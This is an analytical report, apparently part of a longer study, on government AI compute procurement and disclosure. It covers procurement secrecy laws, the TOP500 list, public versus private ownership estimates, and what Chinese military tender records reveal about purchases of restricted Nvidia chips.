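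A government that rents computing power from a cloud company signs a contract with a maximum value, which can be far from what it spends. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a cloud contract with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Orders under such a contract may pay for anything from email storage to thousands of AI chips. Some contracts become known only by accident. In 2021, Microsoft's protest to the GAO over losing a National Security Agency contract revealed that the agency had chosen Amazon for cloud services worth up to $10 billion.

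If a state-owned company or fund buys the chips, the evidence is in its own accounts instead of the government's, and a company with no outside shareholders may not publish its accounts. Humain, for example, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the best public figure for its purchases of Nvidia chips is the limit the US Commerce Department set in its November 2025 approval.

Governments disclose the least about computing power when they buy an AI company's service. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, of which it committed only about $2 million at the start. The notice listed the supplier, the purpose and the contracting office, but no hardware. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the Pentagon is buying from a company that itself rents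 most of the chips it uses.

### Legal grounds for secrecy

The main international rules are in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members include the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan. For covered contracts, a buyer must publish a notice within 72 days of the award that names the supplier and gives either the contract's value or the range of offers considered. China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not members of the agreement, so it does not bind them.

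Members can withhold information when they consider this necessary to protect their essential security interests, if the purchase involves arms or is indispensable for national security or defence. This leaves much of the judgement to the government that wants secrecy. A weather service buying a forecasting computer would struggle to use this exception, though an army could readily use it for the same computer.

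EU law has a similar exception, but judges have read it narrowly. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Austria, which had given contracts for passports and other secure documents directly to one printing company. Austria had not shown that protecting its security required skipping an open competition. Since February 2025, British law has generally required a public buyer that withholds information to say so, unless saying so would itself harm national security. In the United States, an official can skip the usual advance notice of a contract if any wording of the notice would reveal what the agency needs and endanger national security.

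Classified budgets hide even the amount spent on computing power. The United States publishes one total for its National Intelligence Program each year, with no breakdown by agency or purpose. For fiscal 2024, it was $76.5 billion. Greg Lui, a defendant in a smuggling case, allegedly paid $35,000 per chip for H100 servers. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion, less than 5 percent of the total, so an intelligence agency could buy one of the world's larger clusters without visibly changing the published figure.

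Civilian buyers rely more on commercial confidentiality. Suppliers do not want competitors to see their discounts, and procurement laws generally let buyers protect legitimate business secrets. The US Supreme Court made it easier to withhold such information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Many courts had previously required proof that releasing a company's information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information could be confidential if the company customarily kept it private and had given it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

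### Six purchases compared

The table compares six recent purchases, each by a different government or public body. EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together.

| Purchase | Chip model | Number | Price | Site | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department: Lux | AMD MI355X | More than 4,000 | Only a joint total with Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | In part |
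| US Defense Department: OpenAI service | Not published | Not published | Ceiling of $200 million | Data centres not published | Contracting office only |
| EuroHPC: JUPITER | Nvidia GH200 | About 24,000 | €273 million | Jülich, Germany | Yes, for projects that win time in open calls |
| UK: Isambard-AI | Nvidia GH200 | 5,448 | £225 million | Bristol | In part |
| India: first round of the national pool | Several, mostly Nvidia H100 | 18,693 offered | Hourly rates | Suppliers named, but not the site of each chip | In part |
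| Abu Dhabi: government AI cloud | Nvidia Blackwell family | More than 4,000 | $3.54 billion, probably for a wider programme | Abu Dhabi | Government and regulated industries |

Civilian research machines have the best records, but even these have gaps. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* notes that neither AMD nor the server maker HPE gave the number of GPUs in Lux. The laboratory's page gives "4,000+" and a theoretical speed of 317 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) at 64-bit precision. TechRadar divided that speed by AMD's figure for one chip and got about 4,030 GPUs. The price of Lux is harder to work out because Bloomberg Government's *AMD’s AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025) reports only the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery, which is $1 billion.

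Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in science. AMD has named three of the projects, which cover fusion plants, new materials and river flow forecasts. The other half is for AMD and paying customers, who may do proprietary work. Disclosure also varies within the Energy Department. According to The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility*, Idaho National Laboratory's November 2026 release on its new AI machine, Arco, omitted the number of GPUs and the cost, though the GPU model, the H200, is public.

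Published prices can mislead when they cover different things. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use the same Nvidia chip, but the published totals work out to about €11,400 per chip for JUPITER and £41,300 for Isambard-AI, roughly four times as much. EuroHPC bought far more chips for JUPITER and may have negotiated a larger discount, and the Isambard-AI figure probably includes more of the building and running costs. A researcher who estimated the number of chips in a secret machine from its budget could therefore be wrong by a factor of four, even if they knew which chip it used.

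The Abu Dhabi figure is even less useful. CNAS gives a budget of $3.54 billion for a cloud with just over 4,000 chips, or nearly $900,000 per chip. That sum equals 13 billion dirhams, the amount the emirate announced in January 2025 for its whole digital strategy, so it almost certainly pays for much besides the chips. CNAS warns that its investment totals mix early announcements, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, but not necessarily of the chips.

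India's government has named some recipients of chips from its pool. It allocated 4,096 H100s, more than a fifth of the chips in the first round, to Sarvam AI, a start-up building an Indian language model. The pool has since grown to about 38,000 chips. The named allocations reveal more than this total does, because a chip in the pool is only available to rent and could stand idle or serve other customers.

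The Pentagon discloses the least of the six, but a military purpose does not always bring secrecy. Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reports that the agency in charge of American nuclear warheads has announced two machines, Mission and Vision. The announcement gives the laboratory, the suppliers, the Nvidia platform and the planned years of deployment, 2027 and 2028. The agency belongs to the Energy Department, which has long publicised its computers. The agency also benefits from publicity, because the United States relies on simulation instead of nuclear tests, and a well-known supercomputer helps persuade other countries that American warheads still work. The agency most needs to hide its simulation programs and test data.

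### The TOP500 list

The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. Entry is voluntary, and owners usually submit their own results after running LINPACK, a standard program that solves a very large set of linear equations. A typical entry lists the site, the maker, the processor, the number of processor cores and the measured speed.

Readers can work out more from these details than the owner states. The list gives 13,789,440 cores for LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, and each of its processors has 304 cores, so it has exactly 45,360 processors. The entries do not show the price or the users.

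The ranking is also a poor guide to computing power for AI, because LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, while developers train and run AI models with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle, which has Nvidia H100s, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Eagle was less than 30 percent faster on LINPACK, but almost seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic.

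Companies have little reason to take part in the TOP500. The test occupies a machine that could be earning money, and competitors can learn the machine's size from the result. In March 2025 the most powerful AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues could find was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 Nvidia chips and has never been on the list. Public research bodies gain more from the publicity because they have to justify their budgets. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) notes that all of EuroHPC's operational supercomputers were on that list.

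China once used the list in the same way. Its Tianhe-2 held first place from 2013 until 2016, and in June 2020 China had 226 entries, more than any other country. By June 2026 it had 30. Pilz and colleagues say Chinese submissions ended in 2022, while TechSpot says 2023. The exact date is hard to tell from the rankings because an old machine stays on the list until faster ones push it off.

Pilz and colleagues rank China's Sunway OceanLight as the leading AI supercomputer of June 2021, although it has never appeared on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Outsiders learned about it largely from scientific papers by its users.

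Pilz and colleagues presume that Chinese owners wanted to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. The timing supports this explanation, since the United States added Chinese supercomputing bodies to its Entity List in 2015, 2019 and 2021. A laboratory with a highly ranked machine could lose its supply of American processors.

In June 2026 a Chinese machine again topped the TOP500 list of supercomputers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine a speed of 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second, compared with 1.809 exaflops for El Capitan, a machine at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The Shenzhen centre that owns LineShine had little left to lose by reporting it, because the machine uses Chinese processors and the centre had been on the Entity List since 2021.

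*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (Reuters, 2026) reports experts' view that LineShine's first-place result might reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its position in AI. The technical details support this view. LineShine has no AI accelerators, and it fell to fourth place on a related test that allows lower precision, where El Capitan was more than twice as fast.

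One entry does not mean that China has resumed regular reporting. When the next list appeared in November, TOP500 (2026) noted that "no other big system from China was reported". China appears to have published one machine to show off its own processors while still withholding any large machines that depend on foreign chips.

### Public and private shares

Pilz and colleagues tried to fill the gaps in voluntary lists. They looked for machines with AI chips on a single campus and counted those at least 1 percent as fast as the leading machine at the time. The threshold rose as the largest systems grew, which excluded small ones.

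The researchers searched the web for phrases such as "GPU cluster", both in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and country by country. They used a language model to extract about 2,500 possible machines from more than 20,000 web pages. They checked these by hand and added others from the TOP500, company announcements and papers about AI models. They found just over 500 machines for the period. For their figures on ownership, they left out planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful cases, and added some older machines, for a total of 470.

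Epoch AI estimates that companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. The public share, which includes universities, fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent, and joint projects made up the rest. Public computing power still grew by an estimated 1.8 times a year, which would multiply it by 34 over six years, but private computing power grew by 2.7 times a year. xAI's Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each.

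The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, including about 43 percent of Meta's chips but none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think they missed fewer government machines than company ones because governments are more open about their projects.

That difference could change the estimate substantially. Suppose the dataset included half of all public and jointly owned compute but only 12 percent of private compute. Total coverage would be about 14 percent, within the estimated range, but the true private share in 2025 would be about 94 percent instead of 80 percent. Secret government clusters would lower the true private share. The growth of the private share is well established, because it appears across the whole dataset, but the 80 percent figure is a rough estimate.

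Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for machines in China and Hong Kong. Pilz and colleagues do not publish their method or name the machines, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later removed information or served malware. Epoch AI, which maintains the data, removes names and links from the Chinese entries and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a machine with 3,600 chips would appear as one with 4,000. This protects the sources but prevents most readers from checking whether a Chinese entry is real or whether two entries describe the same machine. Researchers can ask Epoch AI for the private data.

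Epoch AI has stopped updating this dataset, and its newer work does not separate public from private owners. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This estimate is based on chip sales and includes chips outside large clusters, so it is not directly comparable with the 80 percent figure. Many other private firms also own chips, so the total private share must be higher than 71 percent, but by an unknown amount.

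### Why ownership understates what a state can use

A government's own chips are only part of the compute available to it. If a ministry owns 4,000 chips, sells half of the computing time on them to companies and rents 10,000 more, ownership data would show 4,000 chips, although the ministry can use the equivalent of 12,000.

The gap can be much larger for short periods. Renting 100,000 H100s for a week at, say, $3 an hour each would cost about $50 million. Buying them at Lui's price would cost $3.5 billion. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in that week, enough for a large AI training run. The government would own no more chips afterward, and its accounts might show only a payment for cloud services.

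Few cloud companies keep 100,000 chips free for a customer who wants them next week, but a government may be able to get priority. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, has allowed American presidents to make companies put defence orders ahead of others.

According to Epoch AI, about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support to further national interests. Companies seem to own most of this compute, so researchers who count chips by owner will usually list it as private, even if a ministry paid for some of it and has priority in using it.

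Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips sold to Chinese companies and does not refer to the government. Using it to measure the Chinese state's computing power would include the servers of shopping and video companies. But counting only the chips that ministries own would miss any time they rent on those servers.

A data centre's location is also a poor guide to who controls it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of them, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. The US government may be able to demand records from those operators or restrict whom they serve. This would give it influence over the chips, but no right to run its own work on them.

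Public sources often do not show who runs a site. Richardson and colleagues found no named operator for 53 percent of the projects and no published GPU count for most of them. They warn that some countries deliberately underreport sensitive projects. Newer research on compute use has focused on companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers use but gives no such estimates for governments.

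### How much governments should publish

Taxpayers have the simplest claim to better records, because a parliament that knows only the maximum value of a contract cannot tell whether a ministry overpaid or left its chips idle. Researchers who need time on a public machine also have a stake in knowing who gets it.

Disclosure can also help enforce export controls. If a seller receives an order in the name of a foreign government ministry, it can compare the order with the ministry's tender and award notice. A public record would make it harder for a smuggler to invent a government customer, though it would not prove that the chips stayed with the ministry.

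Pilz and colleagues argue that officials may not know how much compute their own country has, because companies own most of the largest machines. They suggest that governments could require companies to report their largest AI supercomputers and their total capacity.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports on the location and total computing power of clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the bureau adopted a final rule. The reports would have gone to officials, not the public.

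Security is the strongest reason to withhold details, but it justifies withholding some more than others. A list of sites would help a saboteur, and a list of users could reveal a secret programme. Withholding the location of a very large machine protects it less, because satellites can see its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. LineShine, for example, draws about 42 megawatts. A few hundred chips in an ordinary military building are much easier to hide.

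Secrecy about prices can save public money. Pilz and colleagues cite a trade report which implies that Oak Ridge got a discount of close to 50 percent on the GPUs in its Summit supercomputer. Nvidia might refuse such a discount if other customers could see it and ask for the same. This is a reason to withhold the price of each chip, but it does not justify withholding the cost of the whole project.

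Disclosure is also riskier for some states than for others. A Chinese research centre that reports a new machine may lose its suppliers, while a European one gets favourable publicity. Better procurement laws in Europe or India would not reduce the risk for China, which is unlikely to report machines with restricted chips as long as the United States might punish their owners.

Still, many governments could publish more without revealing much sensitive information. Each year they could report how much compute they own and how much they rent, in rounded numbers of H100-equivalents, and leave out sensitive sites and users. Epoch AI already rounds its Chinese data similarly to protect sources. Governments could delay the figures for military agencies by a year or two, by which time rivals would learn less from them, and give auditors and legislators the full details in private. For rented compute,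 they should report both the chip-hours used and the largest number of chips in use at once, because an annual total would not show that a government used 100,000 chips for one week.

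## What Chinese military purchase records show and leave out

The PLA posts thousands of requests for AI equipment where Chinese companies can read them, even though it has stronger reasons than most buyers to keep its purchases secret. Hundreds of these requests are for advanced American-designed hardware. These are the best public evidence that Chinese military units want American AI chips, but much weaker evidence of how many those units have.

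### How the PLA invites bids

In January 2015 the PLA opened a website for weapons purchases. *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* (International Business Times) reported that the site would list the armed forces' needs and help private companies enter the defence market. The PLA buys ordinary goods and services, including many computers, through another site, the Military Procurement Network.

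In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggest that the PLA publishes so much about its purchases partly because it wants commercial suppliers. China's state-owned defence groups have struggled to develop AI, and software companies can bid only for contracts they know about.

One purchase can produce several notices. A unit may first announce a planned purchase, then publish a tender or a request for quotations with the technical requirements, and later publish an award notice after choosing a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

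For example, a July 2026 purchase plan from the National University of Defense Technology is for one rugged portable workstation to process data at sea trials. The supplier must deliver it to Changsha within a month. The university then tests it against every specification and pays in full within 90 days of accepting it. If a hard disk fails under warranty, the university keeps the failed disk.

State-owned companies, public institutions and military units may bid for the order. Other companies may bid only if they are at least three years old and have no controlling owner from abroad or from Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. The university makes an exception for companies whose product has no Chinese substitute. Under rules like these, a foreign server maker usually cannot bid, so a unit that wants Nvidia chips has to buy them through a Chinese reseller, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

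The plan doesn't name a graphics card. It requires one with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 840 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's RTX 5070 Ti gaming card would meet those requirements, as would several others. The processor requirements match Intel's Core i9-14900K. A researcher who searched for "Nvidia" would miss this order, although an American card could fill it.

Classified purchases go through more restricted channels. In March 2024 the PLA penalised a tendering agency, China Far East International Tendering. According to the Global Times (2024), investigators found that the agency had forwarded procurement announcements over WeChat and email and kept classified documents on ordinary computers. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* reports that the agency was among the top ten bidding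 agencies for classified military projects in 2017.

### Who can read the records

Foreign researchers used to be able to collect these notices in bulk. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of the PLA's use of AI, drew on more than 66,000 records that military units and state defence companies published in 2020. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) drew on a commercial collection of more than 850,000 PLA records from 2020 onward.

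The requests from 2023 and 2024 that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the researchers withhold references to individual documents because they are sensitive. However, the defence university was still posting purchase plans on its own website in July 2026.

A public notice may also contain less than the full tender file. The defence university's January 2025 instructions require bidders to get a digital certificate and obtain the tender file through the Military Procurement Network. A bidder's representative must also bring proof that the company has paid the representative's social insurance for three consecutive months, so an outsider would find it hard to pass as a bidder.

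This change is part of a wider loss of foreign access to Chinese government websites. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible. About 10 percent of the sites explicitly blocked foreign visitors, while most of the other failures seemed to come from poor network connections. These figures cover government sites in general, so they don't show how many military sites block foreigners. However, one motive Brussee found would also apply to military sites. Chinese officials worry that foreign analysts can piece together secrets from many individually harmless documents, and in 2022 China's cabinet told agencies to guard against this.

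Some private databases, including the company records service Qichacha, cut off foreign users in 2022 and 2023. Researchers need company records to find out who owns an obscure reseller that has won a military contract.

As a result, much of the evidence is now in private collections. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, provides its full report on request, as the nonprofit C4ADS does with its underlying data. Even a reader who obtains a copy of a tender may be unable to check whether the buyer later cancelled it.

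### Military requests for Nvidia chips

The most detailed count of chip models comes from WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which summarises a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a particular accelerator. These are the counts for four Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Records | US rules on ordinary sales to China |
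|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | No licence required until October 2023 |

The 177 records can't all be counted as violations of export controls. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so some of the requests may date from before the ban. The 70 records for the A800 come from the year or so when Nvidia could sell it freely to most Chinese buyers, but sales to organisations on the Entity List, such as the defence university, needed a licence even then.

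The buyers included the PLA's rocket, air, aerospace and cyberspace forces. In January 2024 a cyberspace unit asked for servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a program that finds passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. WireScreen reports that another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper, and thinks the unit was building a range for practising attacks on such equipment. *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the *New York Times*, also lists units that simulate nuclear explosions and run war games among the buyers.

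The largest contract in WireScreen's study was worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million). The defence university awarded it to Digital China, a listed distributor, for a cluster of 474 nodes (individual computers). WireScreen's summary doesn't give the type or number of chips, but the price averages about $116,000 a node. Greg Lui, the defendant in the California smuggling case, paid about $281,000 for each server with H100s, so the nodes are unlikely to have held eight H100s each. They could have held older or fewer accelerators, and some may have had none.

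CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick found similar requests in their own collection. Their April 2026 analysis, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reports hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, with help from two Chinese language models. In July 2025 another buyer asked for a server with H20s for simulations. McFaul and Bresnick promised a fuller study of the PLA's requests for computing power.

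Sixteen H100s would fill two ordinary servers and cost about $560,000 at Lui's price. The larger of the two models the laboratory named has 70 billion parameters and would fit on two H100s at 16-bit precision. Sixteen could run several copies of it or adapt it to military data, but a training run of 10^25 operations would take them about 50 years. An order of this size can help a laboratory that uses finished models, but it adds almost nothing to China's capacity to train new ones.

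### Purchases by universities and institutes

Civilian records include more completed deals. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents for an August 2024 *New York Times* investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since October 2022. Some of these organisations were on the Entity List for supporting the Chinese military.

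Reuters had found other purchases earlier that year, in tenders that suppliers fulfilled between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024. *Tech war*, in the South China Morning Post, carries the Reuters report that 11 little-known Chinese retailers sold Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an earthquake agency in Hubei province. The sales were legal in China, and Reuters could not tell whether the chips had arrived before the United States tightened its rules. Nvidia said the products had been widely available before then and were a "negligible fraction" of its worldwide sales.

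Old stock is a good explanation for purchases of A100s, which Nvidia sold freely in China for about two years, but a poor one for H100s, because the US government restricted them before Nvidia began shipping them in volume. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) records that a research institute in Guangdong awarded a contract for ten H100s in April 2024 and that Tsinghua University awarded one for H100s that June. In July, Tsinghua ordered H800s for delivery within ten working days of signing. A supplier who accepts such a deadline probably already has the chips in China or knows someone who does.

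Newer evidence suggests that purchases have continued, though most are small. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS considers this an undercount because it included only chips named in the documents.

The count of 56 chips in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) may include some that nobody had yet agreed to supply. One of the report's examples is a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded, for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. If C4ADS counted those 12, they make up about a fifth of its total. Its firmer cases include an awarded contract for four A100s for a telecommunications institute under China's industry ministry.

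### Nvidia's listed partners

Nvidia names more than 120 Chinese companies as partners on its website. In July 2026 The Wire China compared the list with procurement records and found that at least 23 of the companies had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that were on the Entity List or had military ties. The customers included a PLA unit, subsidiaries of three large defence contractors, and five of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close links to the arms industry. The average contract was worth about $250,000.

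The finding raises questions about how Nvidia vets its partners, but it does not show that all 23 partners sold Nvidia chips to these customers. Many of them also sell other equipment. Shandong Yiran said that none of the three contracts The Wire China asked about included Nvidia products. Shanghai Pusai won an order for a workstation from a unit of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences for about $12,500, which is almost certainly too little for a machine containing an H100.

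Other contracts look more suspicious. Amax's Chinese subsidiary won a contract worth about $480,000 to supply Nanjing University of Science and Technology with servers whose chips had to match Nvidia specifications. The university is on the Entity List, but Chinese companies can lawfully sell it some less powerful Nvidia products made outside the United States, so the contract alone does not prove a violation.

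Nvidia told The Wire China that any company can join its partner network and that membership "does not mean they receive products from us". Nvidia did not answer questions about how it checks its Chinese partners. A company that supplies both commercial customers and weapons laboratories is an obvious route for chips to reach those laboratories, so Nvidia has good reason to find out what its partners sell and to whom.

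### How a purchase becomes hard to see

WireScreen found 374 suppliers behind the transactions it studied. They ranged from large listed companies to firms with a single employee that seemed to exist only to bid for one buyer on the Entity List. In one pattern, a company traded food and, on the same day, sold GPUs under a new name.

Small companies are not necessarily front companies. Chinese procurement favours local suppliers, and a business with 13 employees can resell servers. An investigator needs other signs, such as a change of owner just before a tender or a supplier with only one customer.

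Chips can also go unnoticed in large mixed orders. In late 2022 a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a $354,000 construction contract to a design institute in Liaoning, The Wire China reported from WireScreen's records. The required goods included four Nvidia workstations. A search of contract titles for computing equipment would probably have missed them.

The server's brand can be misleading too. WireScreen reports that military units often asked for Nvidia accelerators in servers from Sugon or Inspur, Chinese brands that the PLA approves. A contract summary would then show a domestic purchase, although the most important parts were American. An investigator would need the parts list to identify them.

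A military unit can rent computing time without taking delivery of any chips. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) framework contract for GPU hours to Paratera, a listed company that sells computing power. At $3 an hour, that would buy about 930,000 hours, or enough to run roughly 106 chips full-time for a year. A framework contract sets terms for future orders, so the PLA may have used much less.

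In July 2024 another unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. A core hour is one hour's use of one processor core, so 18 servers with 64 cores each could supply 10 million in about a year. The figure doesn't show how many GPU hours the unit wanted.

Paratera, which Burgiss calls Beijing Parallel Technology, also won a contract to supply Huazhong University of Science and Technology with time on H800s. A provider with both university and military customers can run their jobs on the same machine. BIS's conditions for H200 sales forbid remote access by military users, but only the provider and its customers would know about a breach.

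Some buyers conceal their names in the official data. The Wire China counted such buyers in its study of Nvidia's partners, and it says a hidden name usually means the buyer is a sensitive body under state control. That is a reasonable guess, but the buyer could belong to the police or a civilian security agency instead of the PLA.

### What a notice proves

The strength of the evidence depends on how far a purchase had gone when the buyer published the record.

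| Record | What it shows | What may still happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent | The unit planned to buy | It drops or changes the plan | One server with eight H100s, January 2025 |
| Tender or request for quotations | The unit asked for offers | Nobody makes an acceptable offer | Sixteen H100s, May 2025 |
| Award notice | The unit chose a supplier | The supplier fails to deliver or sends something else | Accelerators for a cyberspace unit, 2022 |
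| Acceptance record | The goods arrived and passed the buyer's tests | The unit moves or resells them | Held by the buyer |

A company called Sitonholy won the $117,000 order for the accelerators in the third row, in Guangdong province. The records do not show whether it delivered them. The US government sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation, so officials evidently believed it had supplied the military, but that does not confirm this delivery.

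The defence university pays suppliers nothing until the goods pass inspection, which gives them a strong reason to deliver what they promise. A reseller who cannot find A100s may prefer not to bid. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages of suppliers, which suggests that export controls prevent or delay some purchases.

Failed tenders also make records a poor way to count chips. Suppose a unit wants eight A100s. It publishes a notice of intent and a tender, gets no acceptable offers, publishes a second tender and then awards a contract. Adding up the chips in these four records would give 32, but the unit wanted eight and may have received none.

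If tighter controls cause more tenders to fail, the number of records can rise even as deliveries fall. More requests for a banned chip could mean that the PLA is buying more of the chips or that it has to ask more often. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to link every notice to its order, which becomes harder as notices disappear from the internet.

For 2023 and 2024, CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests and 2,857 award notices. These counts don't establish that about a third of the requests succeeded, because several requests may concern one purchase, buyers may not publish every award, and CSET was missing the award notices for the first four months of 2023.

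Secret purchases cause the opposite error. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract may later receive non-public, invitation-only or sole-source ones. The published records could therefore show a supplier's first small sale to the PLA but omit its larger later ones. The published awards total a tiny part of Chinese military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year.

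The public records could thus overstate some purchases and miss others. Nobody knows the size of either error, so researchers cannot assume that they cancel out. A count of published requests therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of American chips the PLA owns.

### Acquiring chips or trying to

WireScreen says in the title of its announcement that the PLA "has been acquiring" advanced American chips. On the page for the full report, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) similarly says that controls did not stop the Chinese military from accessing advanced American computing. John Costello, the report's author, is a former official at the White House cyber office.

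The Wire China, which has the same founder as WireScreen, was more careful with the same records. Its article *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes attempts to buy and notes that the records do not show whether controlled goods ultimately reached the military. This better describes what a tender or an award can prove.

WireScreen's conclusion may still be right. Over several years, PLA units kept publishing requests for chips by name, and suppliers kept winning contracts for them. If resellers had never been able to deliver, buyers would probably have given up or switched to Chinese chips sooner. Smuggling cases and completed civilian purchases show that restricted chips were on sale in China, so it would be surprising if none had reached the PLA.

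That argument shows that some deliveries very likely took place, but it cannot show how many. It is also stronger for A100s, which resellers could have bought before the ban, than for newer chips. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is acquiring" American chips, but acknowledge that they cannot assess from their documents how widely the PLA uses the chips.

### Whether the PLA relies on American chips

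Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. After WireScreen's study came out, an Nvidia spokesperson mocked the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military uses.

The records show that the PLA wants Nvidia chips. One laboratory asked for sixteen in May 2025. The logistics department of China's Central Military Commission published notices that it intended to buy servers with four H100s in July 2024 and a server with eight in January 2025. These three notices add up to at least 28 chips, and CSET has found hundreds of requests. Nvidia may be right that only a few dozen chips arrived, but it has published no evidence for this and would have trouble counting chips that resellers sold without its knowledge.

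A purchase request for Nvidia chips cannot show whether a unit depends on them, meaning that it could not do its work without them. Officials may name Nvidia because they copied an old specification or because their software was written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Rewriting the software for a Huawei chip takes time but may be possible. China's total supply of chips is also weak evidence about an individual laboratory's dependence, because the laboratory may need a particular chip next month.

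Huang's security argument is strongest for weapons and secret command networks, where a hidden flaw could be disastrous. It is weaker for a research server with no internet connection, or for a cyber unit that wants to practise against American equipment. A country that fears American technology can still let its army use it for low-risk work.

The PLA is trying to reduce its use of foreign hardware. In April 2024, the defence university's technical requirements for a software system specified domestic hardware and software, in line with military rules. The system also had to work with x86 servers, the type that Intel and AMD processors made standard, until the domestic equipment was ready. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, examined several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and found more contractors claiming to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's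 AI chips. Reuters, whose report appeared in the Taipei Times (2025), could not confirm the shift or verify all the tenders, but found that PLA-affiliated organisations were seeking and using Huawei chips.

If these rules take hold, Nvidia's name should appear less often in military tenders. The drop could mean that units have switched to Huawei, or that they are buying American chips inside Chinese-brand servers or renting them by the hour. A domestic-hardware rule gives buyers who still want Nvidia chips another reason to leave the company's name out.

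## Estimating computing power that no one has declared

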